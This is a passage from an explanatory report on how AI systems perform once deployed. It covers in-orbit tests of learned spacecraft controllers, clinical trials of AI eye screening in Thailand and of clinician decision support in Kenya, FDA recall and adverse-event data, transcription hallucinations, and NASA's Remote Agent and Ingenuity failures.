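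The team found another problem before launch. Engineers had tested the power supply by making the computer multiply large matrices continuously, which used more power on average than training the network but did not cause the brief surges of current that training did. The problem appeared only when the team trained the network on a ground copy of the payload, and the power cut out after about 30 seconds. The team solved it by running the computer in a lower-power mode.

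### Small numbers and unreported failures

The control flights are encouraging. Three teams trained controllers in simulation, and all three controllers worked in space without further training. *LeLaR* is the most informative because its controller met wheel faults that its training had not included.

But LeLaR's perfect record covers only 13 manoeuvres, so it does not rule out a fairly high failure rate. A controller that failed one turn in five would still complete 13 in a row about 5.5% of the time. The record is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the turns were independent, whereas one satellite made them all within a few days and half of them were nearly identical.

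The tests were also short, and the teams sensibly chose conditions in which a mistake would do little harm. InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and can generate enough power while tumbling, so engineers could switch off a faulty controller without endangering the satellite. Lupu and colleagues' CubeSat could communicate in any orientation and had no engine to change its orbit. Astrobee flew inside a cabin. None of the flights tested a learned controller on a satellite that was already tumbling fast, close to another spacecraft or running out of fuel. A learned controller might help a mission most in these situations, but a failure would also do the most harm.

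The published record probably makes success look more common than it is. Suppose ten teams test a controller in orbit and five succeed. If 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures lead to a paper, the record will contain on average 4.5 successes and one failure, so the success rate will appear to be 82% instead of 50%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for spacecraft.

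Some projects are never fully tested in orbit. *LeLaR* mentions HOPAS, an earlier project to put a learned controller on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite, which ran its full closed-loop tests only in simulation and on the ground. Lupu and colleagues are a welcome exception to selective reporting because they give the results of their failed runs and the settings that caused the failures. If they had published only the last two runs, other engineers would not have learned that a wrong gain and a few seconds' delay could make a network fail even though it could recognise the Moon perfectly well.

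## Studies of clinicians and patients using AI

In medicine, a model's effect usually depends on what people do, whereas on a spacecraft only software connects a network to the motors. A nurse takes the photograph, a clinician decides whether to follow the model's advice, and a patient decides whether to travel to a specialist. Researchers can study these people through observation, cohort studies or randomised trials.

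### What each kind of study can establish

In a field observation, researchers watch people use a system and interview them. This can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, and often their causes. But researchers cannot tell from visits to a few clinics how common a problem is, and people may behave differently while someone is watching.

In a prospective cohort study, researchers decide in advance which patients to include, use the system on all of them and record the results. They can then calculate rates, such as the share of cases the system detects in ordinary clinics. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether patients did better than they would have without AI.

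In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI. If the groups are large enough, they should otherwise be similar, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. They often randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a doctor who learns something from the AI with one patient will remember it with the next. This makes the trial less informative for its size, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees m patients and ρ is the correlation between those patients' outcomes, then

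design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if untreated. Thailand has a national screening programme but too few eye specialists, so Google and its Thai partners tested a deep-learning system that analyses photographs of the retina.

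Deep-learning systems were first tested in the laboratory, where they matched specialists on stored images. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) then compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 images from the Thai programme. The images came from the right country and the right kind of patient, but all of them were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were too poor.

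*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the main tension was between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could produce. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that lighting varied between clinics and affected the photographs. The system rejected some images with blurs or dark areas, and nurses became frustrated when they disagreed with it.

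Under the original protocol, every patient with an ungradable image was referred to an ophthalmologist. For some people this meant an unnecessary journey, a day off work and worry about a disease they did not have. The researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the image and the patient's records. They also saw that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

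The results of a prospective cohort followed. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients whom nine primary care sites had screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and retina specialists checked every image afterwards as a safeguard. For disease that threatened a patient's sight, the results were:

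| | AI system | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system caught more cases than the specialists did, with about the same share of false alarms. This is good evidence that the laboratory accuracy held up in the clinics, though the accuracy estimate is less precise than the size of the cohort suggests. Its 95% confidence interval, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about three times as wide as 7,651 independent results would give, possibly because the researchers obtained a reference diagnosis for only some of the patients.

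Image quality was still a problem. According to a review in Retinal Physician, the system rejected 8% to 39% of images, and poor lighting, limited internet connections and disrupted routines affected the screening. Nearly a third of the patients (31.5%) received a referral, but that figure includes referrals for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as for eye disease.

A made-up clinic shows how accuracy can be high while the service still fails some patients. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have sight-threatening disease. The system rejects the images of 200 people, whether or not they are ill, and has the sensitivity and specificity from the cohort for the rest:

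| | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Image graded | 73 caught, 7 missed | 33 false alarms, 687 correctly cleared |
| Image rejected | 20 | 180 |

If the clinic refers everyone whose image is rejected, 180 healthy people have to see a specialist because of a poor photograph, compared with 33 because of the model's mistakes. If half of the 200 people with rejected images never make the journey, about 10 ill people go undiagnosed, more than the 7 the model missed. Rejected images don't affect the model's accuracy on gradable images. Using a better lamp or a darker room to take clearer photographs might therefore help patients more than improving the model.

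In an undated post, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, Google reports that the system has since been used for more than 600,000 screenings worldwide and licensed to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million more over ten years at no cost to patients. These figures don't measure how many people received treatment in time. The review in Retinal Physician warns that, without enough treatment capacity, screening can identify disease that nobody is able to treat.

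The Thai results also do not apply to other products. The same review describes an English evaluation of eight systems on about 200,000 stored screening records. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most dangerous cases, but the share of people with no visible retinopathy whom they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, 100% of those assigned to AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. The advantage probably comes largely from avoiding a second appointment. A clinic that took photographs on the spot and sent them to a human grader might achieve a similar completion rate, although patients would have to wait for the result. The trial measured completed examinations, which matter only if they lead to treatment for those who need it.

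### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. In 2024, Penda gave them a language model that commented on a visit when they clicked a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. In the next version, AI Consult, GPT-4o automatically reviews each section of the patient's record when the clinician finishes it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice.

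*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of Penda's AI decision support tool at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

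The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The error rates were calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
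| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These improvements are useful, but even with AI Consult, the physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits. Even when the tool's last signal on treatment was green, they found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For the choice of tests, the signal's colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

The physicians judged written notes and never saw the patients. If an alert reminds a clinician to write down a question she has already asked, the note improves without any change in care. This could explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong diagnoses and treatments. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement of this kind would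 usually make a real difference harder to detect, so it does not undermine the result much. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

For the clinicians without access, Penda ran the tool as a silent trial, which it called shadow mode. This let Penda compare how both groups responded to the same kinds of problem. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red signal, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them.

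Part of the reason was technical. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that the tool often responded too late to be useful, because it became much slower when many clinics sent requests at the same time. Tests before its introduction had exposed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, but they did not reveal the slowdown because a handful of testers could not reproduce the load from 15 busy clinics. Engineers rewrote the software so that the average response took less than three seconds.

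During the first month, an induction period, clinicians got used to the tool and Penda adjusted it. Penda then began coaching clinicians individually and telling them how often they left red signals unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red signal fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The AI group made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group in the induction period, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

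Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence that the coaching helped. It may well have, but Penda had also made the tool faster and changed its alert thresholds during the first month. Nobody randomised the coaching, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

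### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A larger effort to measure outcomes began at Penda four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients without knowing which group each patient was in, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures.

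Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that the AI group had slightly more failures before the adjustment.

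The two results can point in opposite directions if the groups worked at different clinics. In this invented example, AI reduces failures at both clinics:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Total | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The total makes AI look harmful because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic that had more failures. In the actual trial, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, so an adjustment was necessary. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance is weak evidence.

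The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take four to five times as many patients, or roughly 42,000. For rarer events such as hospitalisation and death, the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000.

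As in the earlier study, the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the physicians were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. A rough calculation shows why this might not appear in the outcomes. Korom and colleagues' results imply 5.5 fewer visits with diagnostic errors per 100. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, preventing them would lower the failure rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. Co-author Alastair Denniston similarly notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of the conditions seen in primary care get better without much treatment.

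Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. If the physicians were right, clinicians were losing much of the tool's potential benefit, and a better model would not necessarily recover it.

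Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool. Some clinicians in that group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and remembered what they learned. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so it may have had less room to improve than a typical clinic.

The economic results were more favourable. The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial, and it excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system. The share of patients who received antibiotics for fever did not clearly change, so the saving may have come from cheaper drugs.

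### Members of the public and chatbots

AI Consult reads a clinician's record, whereas a chatbot for the public depends on what the user thinks to type. In the randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues, each of the 1,298 participants worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant with AI used one of three language models, and most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

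The researchers measured how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the relevant information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

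The second drop occurred even though the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a language model, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing what to do. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with fewer than 44.2% for participants with a model. The models' lead over participants was therefore much smaller for this decision than for naming a condition, and the decision matters more to a patient.

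Doctors can have similar trouble, though the medical students in the rheumatology trial did not. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no more accurately with AI than without it, and less accurately than the AI alone.

Replacing human participants with simulated ones would save developers time and money. Bean and colleagues tried this by having a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They also varied too little. Their decisions about what to do were either all correct or all incorrect in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model.

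The simulations were also poor at identifying which scenarios were hard for people. Ideally, a regression of the human scores on the simulated ones would have had a slope close to 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for deciding what to do, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming a condition. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model, so they don't prove that simulated patients can never work. But a developer who had relied on these simulations would have expected people to do much better than they did. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model got over 80% of the questions on a topic right while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

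In a University of Oxford statement (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi argues that such systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but only another test with people could show whether that helps.

### What happens to clinicians' own skills

A clinician who relies on AI for years may become worse at working without it, a process called deskilling. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern, citing a multicentre observational study of the risk among doctors who use AI in colonoscopies. Such a study can reveal a decline, but it cannot easily separate lost skill from other changes, such as more difficult patients or a heavier workload.

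The short-term evidence from Penda suggests the opposite. Over about 11 weeks, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians in the AI group had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

This is encouraging, but the clinicians still had AI Consult. They may have learned to write notes that did not trigger an alert, and they knew that the software would probably catch a serious mistake. Eleven weeks is also too short for skills acquired over years to fade. A direct test would switch the tool off for a randomly chosen half of its experienced users and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had never used it.

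Some deskilling could be acceptable if the tool is almost always available. Suppose clinicians make errors in 30% of visits without AI and 25% with it, but after years of use their error rate without it rises to 35%. If the system is down for 10% of visits, the overall error rate is 26%, still below the original 30%. This calculation assumes the 25% stays fixed, but clinicians with weaker skills may also be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong, which would raise it.

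### Where studies of AI in use are scarce

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register of medical studies, and found 8,532 studies that involved AI. Language models sorted them by purpose, design and stage. By this classification, 38% tested AI on past records and another 21% ran it silently on new patients, so in about 59% of the studies the AI could not influence anyone's care.

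About 30% of the studies were randomised. Many were small, with a median of 193 participants. A trial of that size with two equal groups could reliably detect a fall in complications from 20% to about 6%, but few tools are likely to have so large an effect. Only 9% of the studies concerned AI that recommends treatments, where wrong answers can do the most direct harm.

Western Europe, North America and East Asia accounted for 86% of the studies with a known location, while Africa, South America and South Asia together accounted for less than 5%. The true imbalance may be somewhat smaller, because a search of ClinicalTrials.gov could have missed studies listed elsewhere, such as the Thai cohort, which was on a Thai register, and the Penda trial, which was on a Pan-African one. Registration also does not mean that researchers finished a study or published its results, and the language models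 may have misclassified some entries. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but the exact percentages are less so.

### Rare harms, later models and other clinics

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. The Penda trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. When an event does not occur in n patients, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or about one in 1,560 for the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with up to about 250 serious harms annually. The true number may well be zero, and the calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any harm from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of safety.

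A trial also tests only one version of a system. Agweyu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, which was more than a year old by the time their results appeared. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching to another model easy. A newer model might make fewer mistakes but raise more alerts or respond more slowly, and clinicians could then start to ignore it. Repeating the trial for every update would be impractical, but a clinic could run the new model in shadow mode first.

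Results may not transfer to other clinics either. Penda's clinics are private and urban, with electronic records, on-site laboratories and staff who could coach colleagues in using the tool. A rural public clinic might benefit more because its patients have less access to skilled care, or it might benefit less because it lacks the tests and drugs that the AI recommends. Riley, one of the trial's statisticians, told the University of Birmingham that researchers still need to evaluate whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

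## Incident reports after deployment

The Penda trial could put an upper limit on rare harm because its researchers knew how many patients they had enrolled. Incident reports usually come without such a count. A user, manufacturer or operator notices that something went wrong and describes it to a regulator, a public database or an engineering team. Reports can reveal failures that no trial was large enough to find, but their number depends on more than how often a system fails:

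reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

A device with fewer incident reports can fail more often than one with more. Suppose hospitals use device A a million times and report 10% of its failures, and use device B 10,000 times and report half. If the regulator receives 100 reports about A and 20 about B, then A failed about 1,000 times, or in 0.1% of uses, and B failed about 40 times, or in 0.4%. For most medical devices, neither the number of uses nor the share of failures reported is public. A report also rarely establishes whether the AI, the hardware or the user caused the failure.

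### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that it works in a prospective test. If a fault appears later, the manufacturer may recall the device, which can mean either correcting it in place or withdrawing it.

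Two analyses matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) uses a November 2024 search of the records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows devices up to the end of August 2024.

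| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time from clearance to recall | 43% of recalls came within a year | Median of 458 days |
| Earlier clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study |

The 60 devices in the first analysis accounted for 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, 44 a delay or loss of function, 14 physical hazards and 13 biochemical hazards. The total overstates the number of separate faults because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault could count several times.

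The 43% figure is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of devices recalled. Lee and colleagues report that it is about double the figure for all 510(k) devices, but AI devices are mostly new, and a device cleared last year cannot yet have had a late recall. Their survival analysis, which allows for this, estimates that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk therefore seems highest in the first year, although the newness of AI devices may still exaggerate the contrast with older products. Overall, AI devices may do better than others. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them, a lower rate than for other devices on the same route.

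Devices tested clinically before clearance are recalled less often, but it is unclear how much of the difference the testing explains. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. Software built into a machine was recalled much more often (12.1%) than standalone software (2.1%), so hardware could account for part of the gap between devices with and without a study. After adjustment for this and other features, the estimated one-year risk for a typical device was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, with wide and heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges.

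Neither analysis adjusted for how many hospitals used each device. This matters for another of Lee and colleagues' findings, that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that larger companies may have more customers, who find more faults.

The types of fault reported don't show whether the AI caused a problem either. Ren and colleagues checked which problems users and manufacturers had reported for the 43 recalled devices. The most common was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, reported for 12 devices. Software problems affected 11 and wrong or unexpected output 10, though a device could have several types of problem. The records also include mechanical and electrical faults, which could have occurred without any AI in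 the machine.

### What adverse-event reports leave out

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of them: a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood-glucose meter that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad, since their makers may report more diligently.

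All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Without a location, nobody can check whether failures cluster in hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data.

The category of an event can also mislead. Manufacturers classified two events as deaths, both involving users of the glucose meter, but neither description links the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. A system that sends patients' alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both, the alarm had failed to reach the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

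Some failures, such as poor calibration, cannot appear in reports about individual patients. Babic and colleagues point out that predicting an 80% risk for a patient who turns out to be healthy may have been reasonable. The error becomes visible only across a group of patients, so no single doctor would have a reason to report it.

### The TruDi navigation system

A dispute over TruDi, a surgical device, shows how hard it can be to attribute an injury to AI. TruDi displays where a surgeon's instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, the company Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

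A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted the reports about TruDi to the FDA. The agency received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events in roughly four years afterwards. The later reports described injuries to at least 10 people. Reports per year therefore rose about ninefold. The failure rate may not have changed if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, but the investigation gives no figures for use. Publicity can also prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored.

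Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries. Before filing her lawsuit, one of them, Erin Ralph, asked a court to make Acclarent testify. The appeals court's opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), lists the explanations she wanted to investigate: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves, or a defect in the TruDi navigation device, particularly its AI. Her lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he had "no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", the vessel that was injured. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish what TruDi displayed or whether the display was wrong.

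The court refused the request because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of early testimony outweighed the burden on the company. The court did not decide whether the device was defective. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed TruDi. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its report in February 2026.

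The company is right that the reports cannot prove causation, but for the same reason they cannot rule it out. Better evidence would come from recording the position TruDi displayed at each moment, comparing it with the instrument's true position, and repeating the calculation with the older software.

Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and told Reuters that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but did not fully explain each case. Across all devices on the FDA's AI list, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share is a poor estimate of how often AI was at fault, because a software problem may have nothing to do with the AI, and a nurse who reports a wrong reading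 may not know that an algorithm produced it.

### Invented sentences in consultation notes

Many clinics now use speech recognition and language models to turn recorded consultations into notes. These tools can add things that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on thousands of recorded clips and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, such as those that added violence or a false association. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do.

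Those recordings were research interviews, and the tests date from 2023, so the 1% is not an error rate for today's medical tools. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that a product built on Whisper by the company Nabla had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla said that it knew the model could invent text and was addressing the problem. But its tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so although the number of uses was known, nobody could check a suspicious sentence against what the patient had said. A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit may notice an invented drug, but one who relies on it a year later probably won't.

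### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft operators usually have much better records of a failure, because the craft sends back data throughout the mission and engineers examine it. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 probe as an experiment. One part of the program planned the probe's activities, another carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults. Engineers had written its rules and its description of the spacecraft by hand, and no part of it was learned from data, as modern models are.

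The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the probe's ion engine when the plan required. The program was still running and had not crashed, which suggested that some part of it was waiting for something. The engineers stopped the experiment and traced the fault to two processes in the part that carried out the plan. In simplified form, this is what happened:

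1. Process A checked whether anything had changed since it last looked, and found nothing new.
2. Before A could go to sleep, process B recorded a change and sent a signal to wake A. Since A was still awake, the signal had no effect.
3. A went to sleep and waited for the signal it had just missed.
4. B waited for A to respond, so neither could continue.

This is a deadlock. The programmers should have made the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other process could interrupt. The fault appeared only if B acted in the brief gap between them, which had never happened in thousands of runs of this code on the ground. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, there is still about a 74% chance that 3,000 runs will all go well. The timing on the spacecraft may also have made the fault more likely than it was on the ground.

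A group at NASA's Ames Research Center later tested whether a model checker could have found the fault. This type of program works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code, and it found the deadlock. The same group had used the method on a different part of Remote Agent two years earlier and found a fault of the same kind, but nobody had applied it to the code that failed.

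The engineers quickly wrote a fix but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock unlikely to recur. They ran a shorter experiment on 21 May with the fault still in place, and Remote Agent met the remaining objectives. A learned controller runs inside ordinary software like this and can stall in the same way, however good its decisions are. Lupu and colleagues' satellite swung past the Moon because camera frames arrived late, which was also a timing problem outside the network.

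### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity first flew on Mars in April 2021. Its team hoped for up to five flights, but it completed 71 before the flight on 18 January 2024 that ended its mission. It estimated its horizontal speed by photographing the ground and tracking features such as pebbles from one image to the next, using conventional software rather than a learned model. Its designers had developed this software for flat ground with plenty of visible texture, but by 2024 the helicopter had reached an area of smooth sand ripples.

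The flight before had ended in an emergency landing, so the team planned a short vertical hop to check the helicopter. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published its findings in December 2024:

1. Ingenuity climbed to about 12 metres, hovered for a few seconds and began to descend.
2. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation software could no longer find enough features to track.
3. Without a reliable speed estimate, the helicopter probably touched down while moving sideways and hit the slope of a sand ripple.
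4. It tilted so abruptly that the load on the spinning rotor blades snapped all four.
5. The damaged rotor vibrated, tore off the rest of one blade and drew so much power that contact was lost.

The evidence for the shortage of features comes from flight data. The later steps are the investigators' most likely reconstruction, because nobody could examine the wreck. Photographs had at first suggested that the blades broke when they struck the ground, but the investigators concluded that the sudden tilt broke them.

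Ingenuity also shows why a complete count of uses may not be enough to measure risk. The helicopter was lost on one of its 72 flights, a rate of 1.4%, but most of those flights crossed ground where the software worked well. The risk over bare sand was evidently much higher, and too few flights crossed it to measure that risk. A learned navigation system could perhaps use larger or fainter patterns than pebbles, but it would still need some visible pattern. If its training images contained little bare sand, it might report a wrong speed with high confidence, whereas Ingenuity's software recorded that it had run out of features.

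### Why weather forecasts leave few incident reports

Weather centres score every forecast against the weather that followed, which gives them the complete count of errors that medicine lacks, but they rarely have a record connecting a particular forecast with harm. Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 of an operational AI forecast that failed on a particular day and had consequences for anyone are hard to find. ECMWF's lists of known faults come closest. The entry on false rain, for example, lists the places affected, the cause and the fix, but does not record whether anyone lost money because of it.

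Incident reports can understate how often an AI model fails because forecasters compare several models. Suppose an AI model and a physics-based model each miss 20% of floods, and a forecaster issues a warning if either predicts one. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4% of floods, so a record of missed warnings would include one in five of the AI model's misses. In practice, the models often start from the same estimate of current conditions and tend to fail together, so the undercount would be smaller.

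Centres also record errors mainly as averages. A disastrous forecast for one valley would change these averages as little as the false rain did. Probability forecasts are also hard to judge, for the reason Babic and colleagues describe for diagnoses. If a model gives a storm a 10% chance and the storm arrives, the forecast may still have been right. When people die in a flood, the cause could be the forecast, a late warning, a blocked road or a decision to stay at home. An investigator would have to work out what would have happened with a better forecast, which verification scores cannot show.

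### What would make failure rates measurable

The three fields lack different things, so the same reporting form would not help all of them.

| | What the records already provide | What a failure rate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Descriptions of some failures | Number of uses for each software version; stored AI outputs; an estimate of how many failures go unreported |
| Weather | A score for every forecast | An agreed definition of a serious miss; a record of which models the forecaster used and what warning followed |
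| Space | Detailed data on a few flights | A public list of every attempt, including failures; time under AI control; the conditions of each flight |

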